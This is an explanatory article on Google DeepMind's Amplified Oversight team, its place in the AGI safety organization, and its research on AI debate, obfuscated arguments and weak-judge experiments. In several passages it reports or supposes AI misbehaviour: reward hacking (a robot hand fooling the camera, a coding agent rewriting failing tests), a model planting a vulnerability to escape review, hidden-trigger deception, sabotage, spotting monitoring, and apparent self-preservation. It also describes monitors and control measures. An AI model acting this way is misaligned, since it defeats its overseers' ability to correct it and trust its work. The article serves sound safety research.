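# The Amplified Oversight team at Google DeepMind and its place in the AGI Safety and Alignment organization

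## What is the Amplified Oversight team, who works on it and who leads it?

Amplified Oversight is a small research team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. It looks for ways to judge the work of AI systems that are more capable than the people or programs judging them. Developers rely on such judgments in training. A person or a second model scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so when the scorer makes a mistake, training reinforces the wrong behaviour. A scorer who can follow the work will catch most errors. But if a proof or program is too long to follow, the scorer has to judge it by whether it looks right, and models produce more work like this as they improve.

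Reward hacking means earning a high training score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. In a well-known early case, from experiments that OpenAI and DeepMind ran together in 2017, people compared short video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the clip in which it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Because someone noticed the problem, the researchers could fix it by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to see.

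Rohin Shah leads the larger group that includes Amplified Oversight. In a podcast interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Shah said that one of the original reasons for worrying about AI was that superhuman models may make arguments that people struggle to follow. Shah does not expect catastrophe by default. If developers give a model flawed feedback on tasks lasting a week or a month, Shah predicts that it will learn to cheat for a high score over that period, which is far from planning to take over the world. But Shah also took little comfort from the good behaviour of models at the time, because they were not yet capable enough to pose the hard version of the problem.

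The team's name describes its goal. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the group's work first published in August 2024, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) say the overseer should judge an output almost as well as a human who completely understood all the system's reasons for producing it, even if the system has superhuman abilities across a very broad range. The wider field usually calls this scalable oversight, a name the summary also uses for the subteam in one passage. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan prefer "amplified" because their definition concerns one situation at a time, whereas "scalable" can suggest overseeing many situations. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the aim in terms of training, saying that a weak overseer should be able to give a strong system good incentives.

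The team works mostly on debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AIs each commit to an answer to a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge, who may know far less than either AI, picks a winner, and that verdict determines the reward used to train both. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of passports, because the opposing debater has a reason to mention them.

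Debate depends on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested it on images of handwritten digits, with a judge that could see only a few pixels of each image. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when six pixels were picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one not, took turns choosing the six. The result was encouraging, but a digit is much simpler to argue about than a piece of software, and a judge that sees only pixels can't be swayed by rhetoric.

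### The organization in 2024

In 2024, the Amplified Oversight team was a subteam of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), the laboratory's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) ASAT was part of a wider AI Safety and Alignment organization.

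| Level in 2024 | What it contained | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified Oversight | Research on debate and other aids to an overseer | No public name |
| ASAT | AGI Alignment, with subteams for amplified oversight, interpretability and other topics; Frontier Safety | Rohin Shah |
| AI Safety and Alignment organization | ASAT; Gemini Safety; Voices of All in Alignment | Anca Dragan |
| Google DeepMind | The organization above, along with the laboratory's other research and the Gemini models | Demis Hassabis |

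Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and Frontier Safety tests whether models have dangerous capabilities. ASAT had two sister units. Gemini Safety handled safety training for the current versions of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, and Voices of All in Alignment worked on techniques that respect a range of values and viewpoints.

Dragan, a roboticist and professor at the University of California, Berkeley, headed the whole AI Safety and Alignment organization, and Shah headed ASAT within it. Both signed the 2024 summary, and they sat in ASAT's leadership group with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist known for work on AI governance, and Dave Orr, an engineering director. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was executive sponsor, the senior figure who backs a team.

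Shah and colleagues reported that ASAT grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, nearly doubling in about twenty months. When a reader asked for the headcount, Shah said that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excludes people working on present-day safety and on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks). These figures imply that ASAT had between 16 and 26 people at the start of 2023, but this estimate is rough because Shah used only one of several possible boundaries to calculate the growth. Neither Shah nor Dragan gave a figure for Amplified Oversight alone, but as one of several subteams, it is unlikely to have had more than a modest share of the group.

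### The two earlier teams

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. By 2022 it had two groups, the Alignment team led by Shah and the Scalable Alignment team led by Irving. ASAT grew out of both.

Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI and brought the idea of debate with him. Much of the Scalable Alignment team's work in those years aimed to make language models easier for people to check. Sparrow, a dialogue model from 2022, supported its factual answers with evidence from web searches, and human raters judged both the evidence and whether the model followed a list of written rules. Debate has the same aim, but for answers that a rater could not check even with the evidence at hand.

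Irving later left for the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, and became its chief scientist. Irving continued to write papers on debate with former colleagues at Google DeepMind. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) list the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI among the places where ASAT's alumni now work.

### The researchers

It is hard to tell from outside who belongs to Amplified Oversight. In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar identify Neel Nanda as the lead of the interpretability team, but they don't name a lead for Amplified Oversight or list its members. The boundaries between teams inside ASAT are also loose. As of early 2025, Shah did not generally assign people to topics. Members chose their own projects, provided they could persuade Shah that the work had a plausible route to making AI safer and could find enough collaborators.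 Jonah Brown-Cohen and Zachary Kenton are the people most closely associated with the debate research, Brown-Cohen for the theory and Kenton for the experiments.

Brown-Cohen trained at Berkeley in complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied how a weak verifier can check the claims of a powerful, untrusted prover, which is very nearly the oversight problem. Brown-Cohen's early papers were not about AI safety. One, with Prasad Raghavendra, proved limits on how efficiently a class of optimization methods can show that a random set of constraints has no solution. Another, with Arvind Narayanan and others, examined why it is hard to design certain blockchain protocols so that following the rules is each participant's best strategy. A debate protocol similarly has to make honesty the winning strategy.

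The theory that Brown-Cohen took up begins with a result from 2018. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with only polynomial time (a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe that this class contains many problems the judge could not solve alone. Shah and colleagues object that real AI systems do not play perfectly, and that an ideal opponent's ability to refute a lie doesn't help if the actual opponent can't. A dishonest debater can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which is a false argument split into so many hard steps that the opponent cannot find the faulty one.

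Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have written two papers on debate rules that would limit how much computation an honest debater needs. The first, from 2023, was on doubly-efficient debate. The second, from 2025, introduced prover-estimator debate, in which the opponent assigns a probability to each claim and does not have to find the faulty step. A dishonest debater then has to point out which probability is wrong. Shah and Farquhar explain that the debater's own obfuscation should make that task too hard.

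Kenton came to debate differently, by studying what could go wrong and in what kind of system. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Irving and four co-authors described how a language model might deceive or manipulate people because its designers had specified its task badly. A 2022 survey, *Clarifying AI X-Risk*, sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe by technical cause. One cause was flawed feedback, as in reward hacking. The other was goal misgeneralization, where the training feedback is correct but the model learns a different goal that also fits it, and pursues that goal in new situations. Amplified oversight is mainly a remedy for flawed feedback, and Shah and colleagues concede that even a perfect version might not be enough to align a system.

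Kenton was also the first author of *Discovering Agents* (2022), which formally defined an agent in terms of cause and effect. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A chess program counts as an agent because it would have learned different moves in training if the rules rewarded losing, whereas a falling rock does not, because it would fall the same way whatever its landing caused. The paper gave an algorithm for finding such systems from experimental data, and ASAT hoped researchers could one day use such methods to detect goal-directed agents and work out what they were pursuing.

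In 2024 Kenton led the group's first large set of debate experiments, in which weaker language models judged stronger ones. Noah Siegel, János Kramár, Brown-Cohen and Shah were among the co-authors. But authorship is poor evidence of who is on the team. Irving co-wrote the paper on prover-estimator debate, which came out while he was working for the British government. Authorship is also poor evidence of membership for Rishub Jain and Sophie Bridgers, who helped write a paper on AI assistance for human fact-checkers, and for Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and David Lindner, who helped write one on a training method called MONA. Shah and Farquhar group both projects under amplified oversight without saying who belongs to the team.

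### Leadership in late 2026

Shah still led ASAT in the summer of 2026. Farquhar and Shah describe the team as "led by Rohin Shah" and plan to keep investing in amplified oversight. By that summer, Frontier Safety, which made up half of ASAT in the 2024 plan, had become a joint effort of many teams across Google.

It is less clear whether Dragan still ran the wider organization in late 2026, or whether that organization survived in its old form. Dragan co-wrote the 2024 summary but neither of the July 2026 posts, and Shah and Farquhar do not mention Dragan in them. This is weak evidence of a change, because both posts are about ASAT and have little to do with the level above it. The last dated evidence of Dragan at the laboratory is *What to optimize for*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, in which Dragan described working on "the Gemini model today at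 Google DeepMind". Gemini Safety, which was part of Dragan's organization in 2024, still existed in June 2026. In a job advertisement from that month, *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind*, Google DeepMind called it a close partner of the AGI safety team but did not name a common head.

Google DeepMind's leadership changed on 5 August 2026, when Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis publicly announced a reshuffle in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), just after telling staff. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over Google DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting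 to Pichai.

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a report for Fortune, Nolan (2026) quoted engineers who took the missing chief executive title as a sign that Google was absorbing the laboratory. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. ASAT's chain of command now ends with Kavukcuoglu instead of Hassabis. Neither Axios nor Nolan reported on the levels in between, so it is unclear whether Shah's own superior changed.

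There are signs that the team itself survived intact. On 14 August, nine days after the announcement, Google was recruiting for ASAT as a part of DeepMind. Its advertisement, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), listed training techniques "like debate" for aligning superhuman AI among the specialities of ASAT's subteams, alongside research on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, but did not use the name Amplified Oversight.

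A second reorganization followed within weeks, but it most likely did not move Shah's team. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move about 90 people in early September from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy, and some inside the company feared that the group would lose independence. The headline calls the group an AI safety team, but the article describes it as the AI responsibility team. In 2024, Shah and colleagues had listed the Ethics and Responsibility teams as separate groups with which ASAT collaborated.

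ASAT did lose at least one well-known researcher that summer. Alex Turner resigned in June over an agreement that lets the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that months of internal advocacy had failed. Turner's work at ASAT had included activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal signals.

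## What did the August 2024 post say the team was trying to do?

Shah, Dragan and Sebastian Farquhar, a researcher in ASAT, published their summary on 20 August 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment researchers, and reposted it that October in the team's newsletter. They wrote it for other researchers who might build on the work, and they were frank about what had gone badly. Amplified oversight, one of ASAT's three "big bets" at the time, takes up only a few paragraphs, which define it, explain the theory of debate and report some disappointing experiments.

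### The definition

The definition of amplified oversight covers "any single situation", which separates the problem from monitoring. A chatbot may hold millions of conversations a day, and a company that wants to monitor all of them needs something cheap, such as a small model that flags the suspicious ones. Amplified oversight is for cases where nobody can tell whether a single answer is right, even with plenty of time and money to examine it. A method that solves this problem could still be far too expensive to run on every conversation. The cost matters less in training, where developers can score a sample of a model's answers and hope that what the model learns from them applies to the rest.

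The aim is for an ordinary reviewer, with help, to reach the same verdict as a human who understands all the AI's reasons for what it did. Suppose a model writes a program that passes its tests only because it recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results. A reviewer who looked only at the test results would give it full marks, but one who knew why the model wrote each line would fail it. Success is hard to measure because this fully informed human doesn't exist, so researchers have to use questions with known answers and hope that the results hold for questions whose answers are unknown.

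The definition also covers AIs with superhuman capabilities, so hiring an expert would not solve the problem. The AI may surpass every available judge in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge at once, in which case no judge could redo its work, even slowly.

### What the theory promises

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm to see how much debate adds to what a limited judge can do alone. The judge alone can answer the questions in the class P, which are those it can solve quickly. If an AI gives it solutions to check, it can settle the questions in NP, such as whether a very large Sudoku has a solution. With two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle any question in PSPACE, which limits memory instead of time. This limit is much looser because a computer can reuse memory, so PSPACE includes some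 computations that would run for longer than the age of the universe, as well as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how a very long computation can fit into a short debate. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose a dishonest debater claims there are 170. The opponent asks for separate counts below and above 500, and the dishonest debater answers 95 and 75. The first count is right, but the second should be 73, so the opponent asks for the upper range to be split again. After about ten splits, the debaters disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. For a range that runs up to a hundred-digit number, a full count would be infeasible, but the debate would need only about 330 splits.

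However, the opponent has to know the true count in each half to choose which half to challenge. No real debater could know these counts for hundred-digit numbers, though a perfect debater knows them by definition.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater can create the same difficulty on a question that, unlike counting primes, is easy. They had been testing debates between people, with human judges, and had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but they had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

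Two debaters could argue over whether a 600-digit number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the right answer. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime anyway, divides the possible factors up to its square root into a thousand ranges, and states for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these statements is false. To find it, the honest debater would have to locate the factor, and there is no publicly known practical way to do that for a number this long. A guess has about one chance in a thousand of hitting the right range, so the judge will most likely check a true statement and rule for the dishonest debater.

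In this example the honest debater could show the judge the fast test instead. But a model may have learned something only from many similar cases and have no short proof of it. Letting a debater win by claiming that there must be a mistake somewhere would not help, because a dishonest debater could make the same claim about any long, honest argument.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed rules under which an honest debater with limited computing power can win even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. Their motivating example is a model that drafts legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage has to be right, but it would be too expensive to have lawyers read a whole contract each time the model needs a training score.

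In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of the reasoning in a form a person could check. The other debater names one step as mistaken, and a person checks only that step. If the reasoning takes *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, only a little faster than *T*, while the number of human judgements stays constant. The rules also allow cross-examination, in which a debater or the judge questions a separate copy of a debater that cannot see the earlier conversation. This can expose a liar, because copies of an honest debater will agree with each other and a liar's copies may not.

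Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covered judgements that vary from person to person. In their example, a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and leave out any with a clear flaw in their methods. The model excludes one study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If the opposing debater objects, human raters look at the study. The model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

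This version needs more human judgements, in proportion to *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final conclusion is to small shifts in opinion. If a different pool of raters would change the probability of a "yes" by at most *δ* on any single question, the probability of a "yes" at the end changes by at most *Kδ*. The method works best when *K* stays constant as the reasoning gets longer. In the worst case, *K* grows as fast as *T*, and the debate saves no human effort. The method also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, although the majority verdict of repeated debates is more reliable.

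Shah and colleagues wrote that this was "not quite yet what we want". The honest debater's work is manageable relative to the length of the human-checkable argument, but that argument may be enormous. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), Brown-Cohen explained that an argument may be short when an AI is the judge and yet far too long for the AI to write out for a human. If the human version's length were the cube of the AI version's, for instance, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. The debaters could instead start from the short version and expand only the disputed part, splitting it until a person can check a piece. But this brings back the obfuscated argument, because the debaters may know the answer to the original question but not to the smaller ones.

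A reader commented under the 2024 post that a model's unexplained judgment that something is unlikely can be more accurate than any argument it could give. A member of the team strongly agreed and said that the theorists were working on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some of the steps.

### The 2024 experiments

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (July 2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate between large language models (LLMs), using another model in place of the human judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters in the main experiments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and, for comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. All the models they used are now long out of date. The study used nine sets of questions with two possible answers each, and took about five million model calls.

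In three of the sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, such as a science-fiction story. They could quote from it, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. In another five sets, on subjects including school mathematics, logic and advanced science, the judge and the debaters had the same information, so a weak judge's only disadvantage was in ability. The last set combined text with images.

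In each debate, two copies of the model argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Kenton and colleagues compared this with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge questions it, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. They made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues admit that this is a low bar, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time isn't much help. Comparing debate with direct answering is a better test.

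| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, when only the debaters had the text | Debate compared with direct answering, when both sides had the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

A *p*-value of 0.037 means that, if debate made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. This is weak evidence because it was the only positive result among four judges. On the questions with images, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only judge, debate made no significant difference (*p* = 0.11).

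Shah and colleagues listed three disappointing results. In theory, a debate about a hidden text should serve the judge almost as well as reading the text, but judges who could read it did significantly better. When the judge and debaters had the same information, weak judges gained nothing from debate, or almost nothing if GPT-3.5 is included. There was also only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, which must happen for debate to keep working as models improve. To test this last point, Kenton and colleagues had five debaters of different strengths compete and gave them chess-style ratings. All five were more persuasive when they had the correct answer. But when there was no hidden text, the judge was hardly more accurate with highly rated debaters than with low-rated ones.

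Two smaller results were also discouraging. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, although the later rounds are meant to let debaters expose each other's errors. Having a debater draft four versions of each argument and use the most persuasive, as a rough substitute for training it to win, didn't help much either.

Debate's best result came when the AI could choose which side to argue, as it would in practice. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 84% of the questions where both sides had the same information. When it chose wrongly and argued as a consultant, without an opponent, it convinced the judge about as often as when it chose correctly. With an opponent present, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices, but it also rejected some correct ones. In training, a judge that accepts a wrong answer also rewards the AI for giving it. *Human-LLM Deliberation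 as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to ordinary use of AI, where a person often has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Shah and colleagues thought the results were poor because the models were not very good at judging the debaters' arguments, which were themselves quite good. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged, and their findings partly support this explanation. Twelve debates were about logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. The other twelve used questions that invite common misconceptions, and the judge's faulty logic or inattention explains only three of those errors. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited its answer. Better judges would therefore help most with logic puzzles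 and less with ambiguous questions.

The experiments also provide little evidence about debate as a training method, which is its main purpose. The theory predicts accurate verdicts only after training has taught the debaters to play well, but Kenton and colleagues just prompted existing models. Those models had already been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever debater had to defend the wrong answer.

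### The next steps and a warning

ASAT was already training language models to judge debates more as people would. It then planned to train the debaters through debate and check whether the gaps closed. A team member told a reader that the model judges were meant to speed up the research, and that the team imagined using human judges to align a model in practice. The theorists hoped to find rules that would work for arguments too long to write out in a form people could check. Shah and colleagues expected any success in the theoretical work to influence which kinds of debate they tested next.

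They also warned that even perfect amplified oversight might not prevent goal misgeneralization in unfamiliar situations, so they called for work on adversarial training (finding inputs that make a model misbehave and training on them), uncertainty estimation and monitoring. They hoped to evaluate these measures partly through AI control, which tests whether safeguards would hold even if the model were working against its developers.

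### Two objections

One reader of the 2024 post argued that debate fails when the judge lacks the concepts needed to understand an argument. For example, an inventor shows your boss a box that supposedly produces electricity forever. You say perpetual motion is impossible, but your boss doesn't know the physics. The inventor plugs something in, it works, and your boss is convinced.

A member of the team replied that you could break your claim into smaller ones, such as that scientists have tested the principle many times and that the results support it. The inventor has to dispute one of these, and the debate continues on that claim alone until it reaches something your boss can check without understanding the rest, such as the outcome of an experiment. The reader answered that no practical number of experiments can establish a general law for someone who lacks ideas such as energy and entropy,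 because the debaters would have to go through every kind of machine separately. The team member didn't expect a gap so wide that the judge could never grasp the concepts, even with unlimited time and explanation, and wanted to align models in stages to keep the gap small. The reader thought the gaps between people were already too wide.

The team's reply works well for the box, because physicists can cite a long record of experiments. It is weaker for a discovery that only an AI has made. The team member thought a longer debate could probably deal with such a case, but found it hard to say what that debate would look like. A dishonest debater making an obfuscated argument also splits a claim into smaller ones, so the advice to split claims helps only if the honest debater can tell which of the inventor's smaller claims is false.

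The other objection came in 2025, after ASAT published a paper on its overall approach. A reader complained that amplified oversight assumes alignment from the start, because it seems to need debaters and judges who already want the truth. One of the paper's authors replied that the debaters only have to want to win, and that the rules should make honesty the winning move. The theorems assume that the debaters are capable, not that they mean well. But the author conceded that the theorems often show only that honesty is one winning strategy, and that a dishonest one might do equally well. Training may also fail to find the strategy that the theory predicts.

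The author agreed that the judge has to want the truth, and saw no problem with assuming that it does. The reader accepted this assumption for human judges but called it "a wild assumption" for AI ones. The paper suggests using the previous generation of AI, once aligned, to judge the next. The reader doubted that any existing model was fully aligned, and expected each generation to be no better than its judge and probably worse. The author thought alignment could either improve or decay across generations, since a more capable model is better at finding the situations in which a model would misbehave, and developers can then train its successor on them. The objection fails for the debaters but remains open for AI judges, at least until someone measures which of the two happens.

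## How does the team's work relate to interpretability, frontier safety and the rest of ASAT?

ASAT's three "big bets" in 2024 were amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability. Amplified oversight was meant to provide the right learning signal, so that training would produce models that don't pose a risk of catastrophe. Frontier safety was meant to find out whether models could cause a catastrophe at all. Shah and colleagues were more cautious about interpretability, which they called a "potential enabler" of the other two.

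In 2024 the Frontier Safety team worked mostly on the danger that people would misuse models. Even a model that does exactly what people ask could help someone build a weapon. The team had tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, and Shah and colleagues thought the results ruled out extreme risk with high confidence. A model without dangerous capabilities won't cause a catastrophe even if its training went badly, so amplified oversight was research for later models.

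### A coding agent as an illustration

Suppose a company is training an AI agent to fix bugs in a large program. The agent earns a reward when the program passes its tests, and it can edit any file, including the tests. One day it can't find the bug behind a failing test, so it rewrites the test. Every test now passes, and training makes the agent more likely to do the same again.

The company could forbid the agent to change the tests, but sometimes a test is wrong and should be changed. Whoever scores the work has to know whether the change was justified, and it may be one line among thousands. Amplified oversight addresses this part of the problem. A second copy of the model, which is rewarded for finding flaws, points to the altered line and explains what the old test was checking. The first copy can defend the change. The scorer then reads a few lines instead of the whole program, and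 gives a low score if the old test was right.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that debaters could use interpretability tools to argue that an opponent is lying, or that a tool could highlight the claims a model is least sure of. But a model trained against such a tool may learn to fool it, which would make the tool unreliable for a final check. In general, the paper advises developers to use different techniques for training a model and for checking the result.

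Before release, frontier safety researchers would test how much damage the agent could do if it misbehaved. They might check whether it can slip a security hole past a reviewer or tell when someone is monitoring it. An agent that can do neither may still write bad code but is unlikely to do much worse. These evaluations measure only ability, so the company would also have to set up situations where the agent has an incentive to alter a test and see what it does. Interpretability researchers could then investigate any suspicious case. ASAT has done this with a real model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself, and Shah and Farquhar report that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour.

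Once customers are using the agent, running a debate about every job would cost too much. The company could require approval for any change to a test file. A cheap monitor could check every other action and pass the suspicious ones to a more capable model, which would refer a few to a person. Debate could help with the hardest of these cases.

### The April 2025 approach paper

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose thirty authors include Shah, Dragan, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes how the areas are supposed to fit together. For misalignment, where a model knowingly acts against its developers' intentions, the paper proposes two lines of defence. The first is to train a model that has the right goals, and the second is to limit the harm if that fails. Amplified oversight is the starting point of the first line, because the later steps in training need a reliable way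 to tell good behaviour from bad.

| Problem | Main measures in the paper |
|---|---|
| Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Amplified oversight |
| The model behaves well in training but badly in new or rare situations | Training on a wider range of situations; monitoring |
| The model has the wrong goals despite its training | Monitoring; limits on what the model can access |
| A person uses the model to do harm | Tests for dangerous capabilities; restrictions on access; protection against theft of the model |
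| The model causes harm that it did not foresee | Ordinary safety engineering (outside the paper's scope) |
| Harm arises from many people, organizations or AIs acting together | New norms and institutions (outside the paper's scope) |

Another coding example, from the paper, shows how goal misgeneralization could persist despite better scoring. An AI writes code, human programmers review it, and the AI earns a reward for each change they accept. It could learn the goal of writing good code or the goal of getting its changes accepted. Once the developers trust it and give it more permissions, an AI with the second goal might plant a vulnerability that lets it release code without review. Better reviewers would stop rewarding sloppy work. But with perfect reviewers, both goals would earn the same reward, so amplified oversight alone could not distinguish them.

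Shah and colleagues think flawed rewards are very common, but they rate the chance that models will go on to develop harmful long-term goals as anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

For new and rare situations, their main answer is adversarial training, which works only if developers can find the inputs that make the model fail. A deceptive model might misbehave only when it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. Developers can't work out those factors, so they can't write the input that would expose the model. One proposal is to alter the model's internal signals so that it behaves as if it had seen the factors, and then train it on the resulting behavior.

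Amplified oversight also can't reveal what the AI doesn't know. If an AI designs a chemical compound with a destructive property it didn't foresee, a debate between two copies of that AI probably won't reveal it.

The paper also sets out four arguments that a developer could use to show that a model is safe, each relying on a different area of ASAT's work. The simplest, which relies on frontier safety's tests, is that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. Shah and colleagues thought this argument suited the models of early 2025 but might soon stop applying. A developer could then argue that monitors would catch any harmful action in time. The argument from amplified oversight is that training rewarded the right things, so the model should have the right goals, although this is hard to show for unfamiliar situations. The last argument is that researchers understand the model's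 workings well enough to certify it. This depends on interpretability and was still far off.

Monitoring may be ready sooner, but it can't replace amplified oversight in the long run. Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the work of aligning their successors. A model with the right goals would do this work as well as it could. Monitoring might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but it can't make the model use its full abilities, and sabotage is difficult to spot in novel research.

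### How the balance had changed by July 2026

In 2024 the interpretability team worked mainly on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry matches a concept people can recognize. The team tried them on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. Much of the newer work uses probes, small classifiers that each learn from labelled examples to detect one thing, such as a harmful request, in a model's internal signals. Probes need little extra compute because the main model has already done most of the processing. ASAT helped Google build them into its defences against misuse of Gemini.

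This made interpretability more useful, but mainly to other parts of ASAT. The team also built agents that compare two versions of a model, and several projects on Gemini's training have used them. The 2025 paper had suggested giving interpretability tools to debaters, but Shah and Farquhar list no project that does this.

Frontier safety work expanded beyond ASAT as other Google teams took on much of it. Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, in 2024. Later versions also cover misalignment and harmful manipulation. ASAT still supplies some of the tests, including those for stealth.

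Monitoring grew fastest at first. By February 2025 Shah was calling it the biggest change to the team's plans. Much of the work concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. Many researchers doubted that this text reflected a model's real reasoning. ASAT argued that on hard tasks a model has to use the text as working memory, so at least some of the reasoning must appear in it. ASAT has since worked with Google's security teams to build monitors into AI agents that Google uses internally.

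A readable chain of thought shows an overseer some of the AI's reasons without a debate, which makes oversight easier. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shah's median guess was that monitoring the chain of thought would remain useful for another four or five years. ASAT is already preparing for models whose reasoning people can't read.

The other new priority is deep alignment, which means improving the training of current Gemini models in ways that should carry over to later ones. ASAT used to avoid such work because it took a lot of effort and current models seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, and they want to be ready in case those models arrive soon. One project trains models on artificially generated documents to instil good traits, and another examines which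 stages of training give Gemini its safety properties.

Amplified oversight kept its own team through these changes. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists it among Google DeepMind's safety teams, alongside apparently newer groups such as Loss of Control. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, however.

Farquhar and Shah expect ASAT to spend a growing share of its effort putting research into practice, mainly through deep alignment and AI control. They justify amplified oversight as research for very powerful systems, since they consider alignment "the only potentially scalable approach that we know of". They admit that this interest in future systems has probably made ASAT late to some useful work on present ones.

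### How ASAT chooses its projects

Because researchers mostly pick their own projects, no formula sets how much effort each area gets. In a February 2025 recruitment post for Google DeepMind, Shah described Frontier Safety as a partial exception, where people are more often assigned to particular tasks. Shah guessed that his own views drove roughly half of the team's prioritization, through formal authority, persuasion and deference, but called this a "completely made up number".

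Shah wanted the team to pursue "roofshots", projects that are clearly needed and mainly require good execution. He expected a steady run of them to achieve more than a search for breakthroughs. Debate counted as a series of roofshots, so a better experiment or a partial fix to the rules was worth having even without a complete solution to the method's theoretical problems.

Shah also favoured work that an AI company is well placed to do, such as research that Google DeepMind will eventually need to build into its own practice, or research that needs a lot of computing power, access to the best models or confidential knowledge. Training large models to debate fits both descriptions. Shah used to think that the team should work on whatever seemed most important, but came to believe that enough important work was of this kind. For other projects, Shah was more likely to suggest an outside collaboration.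 About ten members of ASAT were mentoring external researchers, and over the previous year they had supervised around 50 people, who produced about 25 papers.

The main shortage was people. Shah estimated that modestly increasing staff would do about ten times as much good as increasing computing power by the same percentage. Debate and monitoring therefore compete mainly for researchers' time.

### Getting the work adopted

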